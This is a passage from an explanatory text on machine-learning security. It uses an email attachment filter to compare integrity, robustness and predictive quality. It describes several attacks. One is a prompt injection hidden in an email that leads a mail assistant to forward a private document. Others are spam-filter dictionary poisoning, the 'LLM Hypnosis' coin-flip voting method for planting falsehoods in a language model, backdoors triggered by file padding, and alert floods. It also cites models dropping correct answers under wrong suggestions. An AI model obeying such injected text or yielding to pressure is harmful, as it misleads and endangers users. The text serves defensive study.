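- It covers only changes within the radius, measured as straight-line distance. Rotating a photograph slightly can move it much further than that. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other kinds of noise that certify regions of other shapes.
- It guarantees that the answer stays the same, which is no help if the answer was wrong to begin with. A filter could be certifiably consistent in calling a piece of malware harmless.
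- The probabilities are estimates from a finite number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies for each certificate and accepted a 0.1% chance that it was wrong. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph.
- In daily use the classifier makes do with far fewer copies and declines to answer if the vote is too close. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a change that splits the vote, even within the certified radius.

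The noise also has to leave the input recognisable. People can still identify a large photograph through heavy noise, but adding noise to every byte of a program would stop it from running and leave the attachment filter with little to classify.

A certificate gives a lower limit on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper limit. For one small network on the leaderboard, a different certification method proves a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and attacks reduce it to 32.64%, so the true value lies between the two. Few models have such a narrow range. In this case it involves a trade-off with accuracy on unaltered photographs, more than half of which the network misclassifies.

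### Text and attack success

Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a change to text is small. Replacing "now" with "not" alters one letter and can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a good paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Some certificates for language models count changed tokens, which is a definite measure, but it classes the swap of "now" for "not" as a small change and the paraphrase as a large one.

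Distance is even less useful for prompt injection, because an attacker who hides instructions in a web page doesn't need to keep the page close to an original. The attacker can use any text that an outsider could put where the model will read it, and nobody can search all such text or define useful limits on it.

Testers run a collection of attacks and report the *attack success rate*, the number of successful attacks divided by the number tried. To test a mail assistant, they might hide an instruction in an incoming message and count the attack as successful if the assistant forwards a private document to the attacker's address. A program can check whether this happened, so testers don't have to agree on what a good answer would have been.

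Robust risk assumes the attacker makes the best possible choice, so any measured success rate can only underestimate it. The size of the underestimate depends on how many attempts the testers make. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But a 1% success rate could also mean that attacks always work in one situation out of 100 and never in the rest. Repeated attempts would then not help the attacker, and 100 attempts per situation would still show a rate of 1%. A test with one attempt per situation gives the same result for both systems, even though the first can be attacked in almost any situation with enough attempts and the second has a single weakness that its owner can look for.

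Anyone publishing an attack success rate should therefore state the number of attempts and whether the attackers could see earlier failures and adjust. A fixed list of old attacks is a weak test, because developers may have trained the model on similar ones. Testers should also measure how well the system does its ordinary work, since an assistant that ignores every email would have an attack success rate of zero.

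### Do attackers make such changes?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most organisations can manage the risk of adversarial attacks, such as tiny calculated changes to images, without robust models.

Their main reason is that attackers usually have an easier option. Someone who can secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record. Malware authors can hide a program's contents with widely available "packing" tools, without studying any model. Attackers also rarely know as much about the model as researchers do. Raff and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacks that always worked with full knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time with partial knowledge.

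They also compare costs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that the robust model does as well on attacks as on anything else, and that all mistakes cost the same. The two models then break even when

z = A × p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. This threshold leaves out the compute needed to train the robust model, which Raff and colleagues estimate at 100 to over 1,000 times the usual amount. Bartoldson and colleagues give a much lower figure of nine times per round, though robust models also tend to need more data and larger networks.

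The assumption of equal costs matters a great deal, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary mistake, solving their equation for z gives

z = rAp / (1 − p + rp)

The robust model can lose 8.7 percentage points of accuracy and still break even if r = 10, and nearly 48 points if r = 100. A high r is plausible for a mail filter, because a false alarm might take a few minutes of an employee's time, while one piece of malware could shut down the company. However, real robust models do worse on attacks than on ordinary inputs, so they are less attractive than the formula implies.

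A more basic problem is that the formula treats p as fixed, although attackers decide how often to attack. If they discover that padding gets files through, they will send more padded files. A company that decides against a robust filter because attacks are rare could therefore see more of them.

Raff and colleagues recommend measures outside the model instead:

- making people register or pay before they can use a service
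- adding hand-written rules
- retraining regularly so that old attacks stop working
- checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand

The last of these puts an upper limit on p, but getting a low limit requires inspecting many files. If the company inspects 300 of the files its filter let through and finds no attacks, it can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than 1% of them. With 98,525 files getting through each day, that could still mean almost a thousand attacks a day. Lowering the limit to about 20 a day would require inspecting some 15,000 files and finding no attacks.

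One of their case studies closely resembles the attachment filter. Researchers took apart an anti-virus product from the company Cylance and found text that it associated with approved programs. Adding that text to malware made the product accept it. Raff and colleagues conclude that robust machine learning was one of the few workable remedies, because anyone could buy the product and study it at home. Their other cases mostly support their argument. In China, for instance, criminals obtained $77 million from a tax office by fooling its facial recognition with stolen photographs and deepfakes. Better identity checks could have prevented this.

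They still recommend robustness for governments, banks and firms that supply models to others, and expect attacks on models to become the easiest route eventually if companies secure everything except their models. Records of past incidents show only what attackers have chosen to do so far. A company needs worst-case tests of what a determined attacker could do to judge whether it is safe or just hasn't been attacked.

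The objection is strongest against changes of 8/255 to every pixel, which require an attacker to control the exact numbers a model receives. It is much weaker against prompt injection, where the attacker writes ordinary sentences and often needs only to send an email. The attachment filter falls in between, since padding a file takes little skill but finding the right padding may take many attempts. The company can find out how many attempts are needed by attacking its own filter, which costs far less than training a robust one.

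## Predictive quality: whether the model is right about the inputs it receives

Robustness concerns the inputs an attacker might construct. Most of a company's mail comes from people who aren't trying to evade its attachment filter, and the company also needs to know how often the filter classifies that mail correctly.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and calibration

On an ordinary day the filter flags 980 of 1,000 malicious attachments and 495 of 99,000 harmless ones. These counts give the usual measures of quality:

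- *Accuracy* is the share of all files that the filter classifies correctly: (980 + 98,505) / 100,000, or 99.5%.
- *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are correct: 980 / 1,475, or 66%.
- *Recall* is the share of malicious files that it flags: 980 / 1,000, or 98%.

Accuracy is not very informative when one class is rare. If 1% of files were malicious, a filter that let every file through would be 99% accurate, with a recall of zero for malicious files.

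*Calibration* is how well the filter's probability scores match the actual share of malicious files. It matters if the company uses the scores directly, for instance by deleting files scored above 99% and sending those between 50% and 99% to an analyst. A filter can rank every file in the right order and still give scores that are far too high.

### When the mix of inputs changes

Suppose a criminal gang shuts down and the malicious share of the mail falls from 1% to 0.1%. The remaining malicious files look much like the old ones, so the filter still catches 98% of them, and it still flags 0.5% of harmless files.

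| | 1% malicious | 0.1% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught | 980 | 98 |
| False alarms | 495 | about 500 |
| Recall | 98% | 98% |
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Precision | 66% | 16% |

If π is the malicious share, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Five in six alarms are now false, even though the filter has not changed and nobody has attacked it. The company would have to cut the false-positive rate tenfold, to about 0.05%, to bring precision back to 66%. Raising the threshold might achieve this, but it would probably lower recall somewhat.

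The model's scores are also no longer calibrated. A score of 90% used to mean odds of 9:1 that a file was malicious. The odds that any file is malicious have fallen from 1:99 to 1:999, so the odds for a file with this score fall in the same proportion, to about 0.89:1, and only 47% of such files are now malicious. If the company knows the new share of malicious files, it can correct the scores with this arithmetic instead of retraining the model.

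The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's error rates while ignoring how rare attacks are. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) cites Axelsson's paper on this problem in intrusion detection, which uses software to watch a network for attacks. Intrusion detection systems often have false alarm rates above 95%, according to *Cry Wolf* (2020), which describes a platform for experiments on security analysts.

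A change in the inputs or in their right answers is called *distribution shift*, or drift. *Learn to Adapt* (2022) distinguishes virtual drift, in which only the inputs change, from real drift, in which the probability of each answer for a given input changes. If the company opens an office in Japan, the filter will receive unfamiliar documents, but the right answer for each kind of document will stay the same. This is virtual drift, and more examples of Japanese documents would help. Real drift occurs if criminals adopt a remote-support tool that technicians used to email to customers. A file that was once almost certainly harmless may now be malicious, so the old examples of the tool have become misleading.

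### Poisoning that lowers quality in general

Some attackers want to make a model's predictions worse in general. A competitor may want to discredit a product, or a spammer may want people to switch off their spam filters. In *indiscriminate poisoning*, attackers do this by tampering with the training data. Unlike a backdoor, which can leave accuracy unchanged, this attack succeeds only if predictive quality falls.

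One of the first such attacks on a security product dates from 2008. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes starts by giving each word w a score

score(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

where s(w) is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h(w) is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose "invoice" appears in 50 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 5 of 5,000 spam messages. Its score is 0.09, which suggests legitimate mail. An attacker then sends 101 spam messages that each contain an entire English dictionary. The word now appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.68. The same thing happens to the rest of the dictionary, so ordinary mail starts to look like spam.

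The researchers trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, plus attack messages correctly labelled as spam, and tested it on other messages. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that the researchers judged it useless to most users. It classified real spam about as well as before.

The attack was less subtle than the 1% figure implies. In a version that used 90,000 common words from internet newsgroups, 204 attack messages contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original dataset, so the attacker had written about 86% of the combined text. A defence that measured each message's effect on training and excluded the harmful ones greatly reduced the damage.

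Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an earlier experiment at Dalhousie University, in which researchers added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. Precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

Both experiments used simple filters that count words. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) reports that existing attacks by someone who can access only the training data were weak and often failed against deep networks. Papernot and colleagues cite an experiment in which degrading even an older kind of classifier required an attacker to flip about 40% of the labels at random, or 30% when choosing which labels to flip.

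Papernot and colleagues also cite a theoretical limit. No learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε if an attacker controls more than

ε / (1 + ε)

of the training data. For an error rate of 0.5%, the limit is just under 0.5% of the data, or about 10,000 of the filter's 2 million training files. An attacker who exceeds this limit won't necessarily do much harm, since the guarantee has to cover the worst possible poison.

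A company can usually catch indiscriminate poisoning by comparing each new version of its model with the old one before release. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) notes that most of these attacks would fail such a validation stage. As with backdoors, test files drawn from the same submissions as the training data may carry the attacker's false labels, so the company needs test files that outsiders can't influence.

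### Floods of false alarms

An attacker can also make a model less useful without changing it. Someone who finds a harmless file that the filter flags can send many variations of it. If 10,000 arrive in a day and the filter flags them all, precision falls from 66% to 8.5%. At two minutes per alarm, analysts then need over 380 hours a day instead of 49 to find the same 980 real cases.

Intrusion detection faced this problem early. In March 2001 the FBI warned about Stick, an unreleased program that automated what *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) calls the alert flood attack. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) treats the human operator as the limiting resource, since a company can add hardware more easily than analysts. It proposes reporting less during a flood, even if this means dropping some alerts. Marshall and colleagues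 suggest limiting the number of alerts from any one source. Both measures may discard real alerts, and an attacker can get around the second by using many email accounts.

*RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes an attack on people's trust in a detector. A website uses one model to recognise hate speech and a second to detect posts altered to fool the first. The attacker alters a hateful post so that the second model raises an alarm even though the first still classifies the post correctly. Moderators who keep checking such alarms and finding no error lose time, and may eventually stop using the detector. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrates that attackers can also make a language model's safety filters reject legitimate requests.

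It is less certain how much a flood of false alarms impairs the people reading them. *Cry Wolf* cites research showing that operators perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common, but in 2020 it found few published experiments that measured security analysts' performance.

### Corrupted feedback

Attackers can also corrupt systems that learn from their users. A search engine, for example, may treat a click as a sign that a result was relevant. *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods* (2023) simulates users who do the opposite of what a perfect user would do. They are most likely to click on the least relevant results, and they never stop browsing early. The ranking system then learns to rank less relevant results higher.

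Language model companies also collect users' votes on answers and use them in later training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied what one malicious user could do with votes alone. Users can't write the model's answers, so the attacker asks the model to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads or a false one for tails. The attacker then votes for the false statement whenever it appears. A roughly even chance works well because the attacker has nothing to vote for if the model never gives the false statement, and the training changes little if the model always gives it.

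The researchers first measured the effect of such training in the best case for an attacker. They put 200 poisoned examples directly into a set of 2,000, which an ordinary user could not do, and trained a language model with about 7 billion weights on it. The model then chose the planted falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of answers to open questions. The researchers report that the attack also works using only prompts and votes, with hundreds of interactions.

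The model scored 63.2% on a general knowledge test before the training and 62.9% after. The attack therefore damages behavioural integrity more than predictive quality, and a company that monitored only general scores would miss it. An attacker could probably use votes to lower general quality too, but would have to outweigh honest users on many subjects at once.

### Monitoring quality when labels arrive late

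The filter's recall on Monday's mail depends on how many malicious files got through that day. The company may not learn that number until an anti-virus firm recognises the malware weeks later or somebody's computer starts behaving strangely, and some missed files are never discovered. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes delayed or incomplete labels as a problem in many fields, and tries to estimate both a model's current performance and how much each possible repair would improve it.

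One common substitute is to compare recent inputs with the training data. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of monitoring practice, lists the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic among the methods that need no labels:

D = max over x of |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

For file sizes, F(x) is the share of files no larger than x. If 30% of the old files but 45% of the new ones are under 100 kilobytes, D is at least 0.15. With 100,000 files in each group, the usual test raises an alarm when D exceeds about 0.006, so a shift of less than one percentage point can trigger it. The test can therefore detect changes that don't affect the filter's quality, such as a new scanner that produces slightly larger PDFs.

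*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tries to avoid alarms about harmless shifts by tracking how much models disagree on new inputs. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the inputs have changed. Other methods that use no labels estimate errors from the model's own probabilities. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) points out that their guarantees assume the model is still well calibrated. That assumption is unreliable because the shift may have ruined the calibration.

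That paper's own method combines many automatic labels with a few true ones. Suppose a second language model judges 4% of a mail assistant's answers to be wrong. People check 500 answers at random and find that 7% are wrong, while the second model had marked 5% of those same answers as wrong. The estimated error rate is then

4% + (7% − 5%) = 6%

The automatic labels cover all the answers, and the human checks correct the labels' bias. The correction is much less precise for rare errors. If analysts inspect 1,000 of the files the filter let through and find three malicious ones, the total number of malicious files let through that day could plausibly be from about 60 to 860.

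### Telling an attack from an honest change

Suppose the filter's daily alarms drop from 1,475 to about 598. If recall and the false-positive rate are unchanged, the malicious share of files has fallen to 0.1%, and the filter misses two malicious files a day. But attackers may instead have found a padding that gets malicious files past the filter. If 1,000 malicious files still arrive each day and the filter catches only about 103 of them, it also produces about 598 alarms, but it misses almost 900 malicious files. Because the alarm count is the same in both cases, the company has to inspect some of the files the filter let through to tell which has happened.

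Most drift detectors assume that changes happen independently of the deployed model, according to *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018). Attackers violate this assumption because they choose their inputs in response to the model. They can also attack the monitoring by injecting a fake change while the data are stable, which raises a false alarm, or by adding contradictory examples during a real change so that the model adapts wrongly (*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, 2020). Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer show in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024) that common detectors miss some real changes.

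The distinction between an honest change and an attack matters because the usual response to an honest change is to retrain on recent data, which may be what an attacker wants. Telling them apart requires combining statistics on the inputs with information about where they came from. A new kind of file is more likely to reflect an honest change if it comes from hundreds of long-standing customers than if it comes from 20 accounts created last week. Marshall and colleagues recommend an alert when several classifiers disagree strongly about inputs from a single user or a small group.

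A fixed set of trusted test files also helps narrow down the cause of a drop in accuracy. If a retrained filter does worse on those files than before, something probably went wrong in training. If it does as well as before on them but worse on current mail, the mail has changed, although the test can't show whether anyone changed it on purpose.

### Is predictive quality a security goal?

Vassilev and colleagues exclude inaccuracy that occurs without an adversary from NIST's taxonomy of attacks. This seems sensible. If the filter misses a file type because the training set had no examples of it, the company can collect some and retrain, and nobody will be trying to get around the fix. Counting every wrong answer as a security failure would also make the security team responsible for ordinary errors, such as bad film recommendations.

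However, conventional security also covers accidents, so a model's errors could be a security problem even without an attacker. A power cut makes email unavailable just as an attack would, and a sensible company plans for both. If a spam filter hides every legitimate message, its users may be no better off than if the mail server were down.

Papernot and colleagues, like Carnegie Mellon's chapter, count attacks on output quality as attacks on availability, but they add that availability is well defined only for the whole system, not for a model in isolation. For example, the attachment filter's 495 false alarms a day may be tolerable with ten analysts but amount to an outage with one.

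Researchers distinguish availability attacks from integrity attacks in different ways. Nelson and colleagues classify attacks that cause false positives as violations of availability and those that cause false negatives as violations of integrity. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) counts an attack as an availability attack only if it raises both kinds of error and leaves the model unfit for any prediction. The first definition includes some very narrow attacks, such as Nelson and colleagues' example of a contractor who poisons a customer's spam filter so that it hides a competitor's bid. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes a similar attack that teaches malware detectors to block one harmless program without changing their overall performance. These attacks deny somebody a service but barely affect predictive quality.

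The stronger argument for treating quality as a security matter is that an operator has to measure quality to notice an attack on it. To detect such an attack from the usual performance figures, a company needs enough true labels to calculate them. Suppose the company tests its filter's recall each month on 100 fresh malicious files. An attack that lowers recall from 98% to 95% would raise the number of missed files from 20 to 50 a day. But even without an attack, the filter would catch 95 or fewer of the 100 test files about one month in 20.

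Low predictive quality can also lead people to remove a protection. Users who find half their legitimate mail in the spam folder may turn the filter off, which Nelson and colleagues expect a spammer to want.

Preventing and detecting deliberate damage to a model's quality therefore seem to be security tasks. Improving a model that nobody is attacking is mostly engineering, but improving the attachment filter is a security task because the filter is itself a security control.

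## Whether the three are separate security goals

Goals are fully separate if a model can meet any of them while missing the others. With three goals there are eight combinations to check, and the company needs a definite target for each goal before it can say whether its attachment filter meets it. Suppose it chooses these:

- Integrity: the mail server runs the approved version, and nobody has tampered with the file or the training data.
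- Robustness: the filter catches at least 90% of malicious files, whatever padding of up to 10 kilobytes an attacker adds.
- Predictive quality: the filter catches at least 95% of the malicious files in each day's mail and flags at most 1% of the harmless ones.

### Eight cases

| Integrity | Robustness | Quality | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | Met | Met | The approved filter catches 98% of the day's malicious files, and would still catch 93% after the worst padding |
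| Missed | Met | Met | A technician installs another supplier's filter without approval, and it does equally well |
| Met | Missed | Met | The approved filter catches 98% of the day's malicious files, but would catch only 38% after the worst padding |
| Met | Met | Missed | The company opens an office in Japan, and the approved filter flags 5% of all harmless files because it has seen few Japanese documents |
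| Missed | Missed | Met | Poisoned training data planted a backdoor, so any malicious file gets through if its padding contains a certain string |
| Missed | Met | Missed | An intruder alters the weights so that the filter flags every file |
| Met | Missed | Missed | Nobody has retrained the approved filter for three years, and it misses a fifth of new malware even without padding |
| Missed | Missed | Missed | A memory fault changes one weight, and the filter passes nearly everything |

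Every combination has a case, but the Japanese office and the filter that flags everything work only if the robustness target covers just malicious files. The usual measure, robust accuracy, covers all inputs and can't exceed ordinary accuracy on the same inputs. If the company required 95% robust accuracy and 95% ordinary accuracy on the same files, any filter that met the robustness target would also meet the quality target, so neither case would be possible.

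Whether robustness is separate from quality also depends on how robustness is defined. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) calls a classifier robust at an input if its answer stays the same under every change up to a certain size, and astute if that answer is also right. A filter that flags everything is perfectly robust in this sense but useless. Robustness that requires only consistency is therefore easy to separate from quality, but it isn't worth much as a security goal. Requiring correct answers as well makes it a more useful goal, but one that overlaps with quality.

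Whether a backdoored filter also fails its robustness target depends on where the trigger goes. If the attacker has to put the trigger string in the file's metadata, a test that varies only the padding will never find the backdoor. The filter then meets its robustness target and fails only on integrity.

The unauthorised replacement is a clearer case, and it matters even if the new model works equally well. The company has tested only the approved filter, so it has no evidence about the replacement until somebody tests that too. Even good test results wouldn't rule out a backdoor.

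### How one failure leads to another

A loss of integrity can reduce robustness or predictive quality, as the backdoor and the memory fault show. Predictive quality also limits robustness as a matter of arithmetic. The old filter catches only 80% of new malware without padding, so it can't catch 90% with padding.

Poor robustness lowers predictive quality once attackers take advantage of it. The filter that would catch 98% of ordinary malicious files but 38% after the worst padding loses up to 60 percentage points. If a share q of the malicious files arrives with the most effective padding, then

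recall = 98% − 60% × q

The company misses its 95% target as soon as q exceeds 5%. If every attacker pads well, recall falls to 38%, the same as the robust figure.

A robustness failure can also lead to an integrity failure. Suppose the company adds each day's unflagged files to its next training set and labels them harmless. Padded malware that got past the filter then becomes poisoned training data. An attacker can use this to plant a backdoor without breaking into the training system.

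Integrity is the easiest of the three goals to separate, because it concerns where a model came from, while the other two concern how well it works. Robustness and predictive quality are harder to separate from each other, and improving one may damage the other.

### A case where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a set of data for which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

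- The strong feature x_1 equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise.
- Each of the d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is a small number.

With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the random variation largely cancels out in the average of all 10,000, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.9% of the time. To maximize accuracy, a classifier should therefore follow the weak features and mostly ignore the strong one.

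Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06. Shifting each weak feature by that amount towards the wrong label moves its mean from ηy to −ηy, and the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign, and it is still right 95% of the time.

The theorem says that any classifier with ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

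δ × p / (1 − p)

To see why, divide the unaltered examples into two groups. In 95% of them the strong feature is right and agrees with the weak ones. In the other 5% the strong feature is wrong and disagrees with them. (This ignores the very rare cases where the weak features are misleading as a group, which the full proof handles.) Let e_a be the classifier's error rate on the first group and e_d its error rate on the second. Then

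ordinary error = 0.95 × e_a + 0.05 × e_d

The attack reverses the weak features. An example from the first group now looks exactly like an unaltered example from the second group with the opposite label, and the classifier has no way to tell them apart. It gets the attacked example right only if it follows the strong feature, which on unaltered examples in the second group would be a mistake. The same reasoning applies in the other direction, so

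accuracy under attack = 0.95 × e_d + 0.05 × e_a

A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy makes errors on 1% of examples. Its accuracy under attack is highest when all those errors fall in the second group, which gives e_d = 0.01 / 0.05 = 20% and e_a = 0. It therefore gets at most 0.95 × 20% = 19% of attacked examples right. Tsipras and colleagues give the same figure, and add that a classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy is at most 76% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

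More training data wouldn't help, because the theorem applies to every classifier, including one that knows the exact distribution. The gain in ordinary accuracy from 95% to 99% comes from information that the attacker can reverse.

The researchers also measured the trade-off on real images. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, adversarial training against small changes left ordinary accuracy almost the same (99.36%, compared with 99.31% without it). On the CIFAR-10 photographs, training against changes of 8/255 lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.20% to 79.57% and raised robust accuracy from zero to 41.93%. Training instead on an equal mixture of altered and unaltered photographs raised ordinary accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%.

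### Do the altered inputs keep their labels?

An adversarial example is an altered input whose right answer is supposed to stay the same. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the altered inputs in a simplified, two-feature version of this construction are not proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition.

The objection has some force in the numerical example above. After the attack, the strong feature typically favours the original label by 19 to 1, but the weak features together favour the other label by about 66 million to 1 (e^18). It seems odd to call the other label a mistake, because anyone who knew how the data were generated and saw only the altered input would choose it, and would nearly always be right about unaltered data.

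Whether it is a mistake depends on what determines the label. A photograph's label is what people see in it, so a picture that has come to look like a truck should arguably be labeled a truck. The label of an attachment depends on what the file does when opened, so malware that shares 10,000 incidental features with harmless files is still malware. An attacker can easily change strings, file sizes and padding, but changing what the program does would defeat the attacker's purpose. The construction may therefore be a better model of the attachment filter than of the image classifiers it was meant to explain.

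### Do real classes overlap?

Yang and colleagues argue that real image data lack the structure that makes the conflict unavoidable. They call a dataset r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They measure distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

They measured this distance in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, or about 54 steps out of 255, while an attacker in the usual tests can change each pixel value by only 8 steps. The margin was narrowest in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the distance was about three times the usual change. That figure required excluding three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257.

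If the classes are r-separated, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to every change smaller than r. Such a change leaves an image less than r from its own class and more than r from all the others, so the nearest class stays the same. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from training methods. Robust networks in their experiments did much better on their training images than on new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed this gap for two of the methods.

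The theorem is sound, but the measurements are weaker evidence than they look, because a wide separation in a finite sample doesn't show that the underlying classes are separate. Two random lists of thousands of numbers nearly always differ a lot in at least one place, so a sample from the constructed data of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features, two examples with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 3 in some feature, and the attacker can change each feature by only 0.06. Yet no classifier for those data can be both 99% accurate and more than 19% accurate under attack. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns the whole distribution and their measurements concern particular images.

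There is also some direct evidence of overlap. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about a tenth of their altered photographs no longer fitted the original labels. Those photographs were altered by at most 8 steps, so the 54-step distance between the nearest training images is a poor guide to where the classes end.

### More data and the current gap

Another reply is that robust models need more data. Papernot and colleagues had already described a trade-off between accuracy and robustness in 2016, but specifically for learning from limited data, so the trade-off could disappear as datasets grow.

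In early experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training with very few images made digit classifiers more accurate on unaltered images, because the altered images served as extra training examples. As the training set grew, this benefit vanished and the adversarially trained classifiers became less accurate than normally trained ones.

Over a longer period, both measures have improved together. The robust CIFAR-10 model of 2018 scored 79.57% on unaltered photographs and 41.93% on altered ones. The 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues, which had far more training data and a much larger network, scored 93.68% and 73.71%, despite facing a stronger set of attacks. The 2018 model was therefore well below any limit on the two measures.

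Data may have contributed less to this than model size and training method. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more. The attacks included random noise, masks and changes of style, so these results measure robustness to unusual images more than robustness to an attacker who searches for the most damaging change.

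The most complete comparison is by Bunzel, who looked up the accuracy of an ordinary model of the same or a similar design for each of 186 robust models published up to 2024. The table shows how many percentage points lower the robust models' ordinary accuracy was on average. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Test | Robust models | Average loss, all matches | Average loss, exact matches only |
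|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, changes of 8/255 | 98 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance 0.5 | 20 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, changes of 8/255 | 38 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, changes of 4/255 | 30 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

Two robust models were each about 0.4 points more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, so not every robust model loses accuracy. One of them was an ImageNet model, and for many ImageNet designs the comparison favors the robust models because the ordinary model was trained with an original recipe that has since been improved. None of the 186 robust models matched the best ordinary model on its test. The gap has narrowed over the years, but in the most recent year it was still at least 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on ImageNet.

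The loss also depends on the training method. Hou and Liu gave unaltered photographs more weight in training. In their smaller network, doubling this weight raised ordinary accuracy from 92.08% to 92.77% and robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.45% to 44.85%. In their larger network, doubling it raised ordinary accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56%, but robust accuracy fell from 48.27% to 46.63%.

Much of the present gap is probably due to training methods, as Yang and colleagues argue, because the results would not be so mixed if robustness always reduced accuracy. The theorem still shows that accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict on some tasks, but nobody has established which real tasks those are. For the next few years, a company that wants a robust image classifier should expect to lose some accuracy.

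Language models show the same separation between the two goals under a different kind of pressure. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) tested whether models keep a correct answer when somebody suggests a wrong one. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, answered 68.5% of questions correctly at first, but an explicit wrong suggestion overturned all of those correct answers. Llama 4 Maverick had a similar initial accuracy of 67.7% and still scored 58.1% on the paper's measure of accuracy under pressure. The initial scores therefore did not show how differently the two models would respond to wrong suggestions.

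### Comparing defences on more than one goal

A defence can advance one goal and set back another, so a single score can't rank defences fairly. In their 2025 taxonomy for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring all the relevant properties of a new defence together and plotting them against each other.

One defence is clearly better than another only if it does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one, which economists call a Pareto improvement. On the CIFAR-10 tests, Hou and Liu's adjustable model was a Pareto improvement over the model trained only against changes of 8/255, because it did better on both unaltered and altered photographs. The ordinary model was slightly more accurate than the adjustable one but much less robust, so neither is clearly better, and the choice depends on how often the operator expects attacks and how much harm each attack would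 do.

Protecting integrity may also reduce accuracy. Majority voting among separately trained filters, for example, limits the effect of poisoned files but probably reduces accuracy somewhat. Vassilev and colleagues also report that robust training can worsen fairness, so that a model's errors fall more heavily on some groups of people. They say that in most cases no trade-off is mathematically best, so organisations have to decide which properties matter most for a particular use.

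Such comparisons take a lot of work, since each extra property needs another set of tests. Their reliability also depends on the attacks they include. Vassilev and colleagues note that new defences often look very powerful until somebody tries an attack the inventors did not foresee, and they want inventors to try to break their own defences.

### Other ways to divide the subject

Most researchers divide attacks on models by the established goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Papernot and colleagues did so in 2016, counting any output the attacker chooses as a violation of integrity. They treated robustness, including robustness to drift, as an aim of defenders instead of a fourth goal. A filter that fails on Japanese documents would lack robustness in their terms. If model integrity, robustness and predictive quality are treated as separate goals, the filter fails on predictive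 quality, because nobody has altered the documents.

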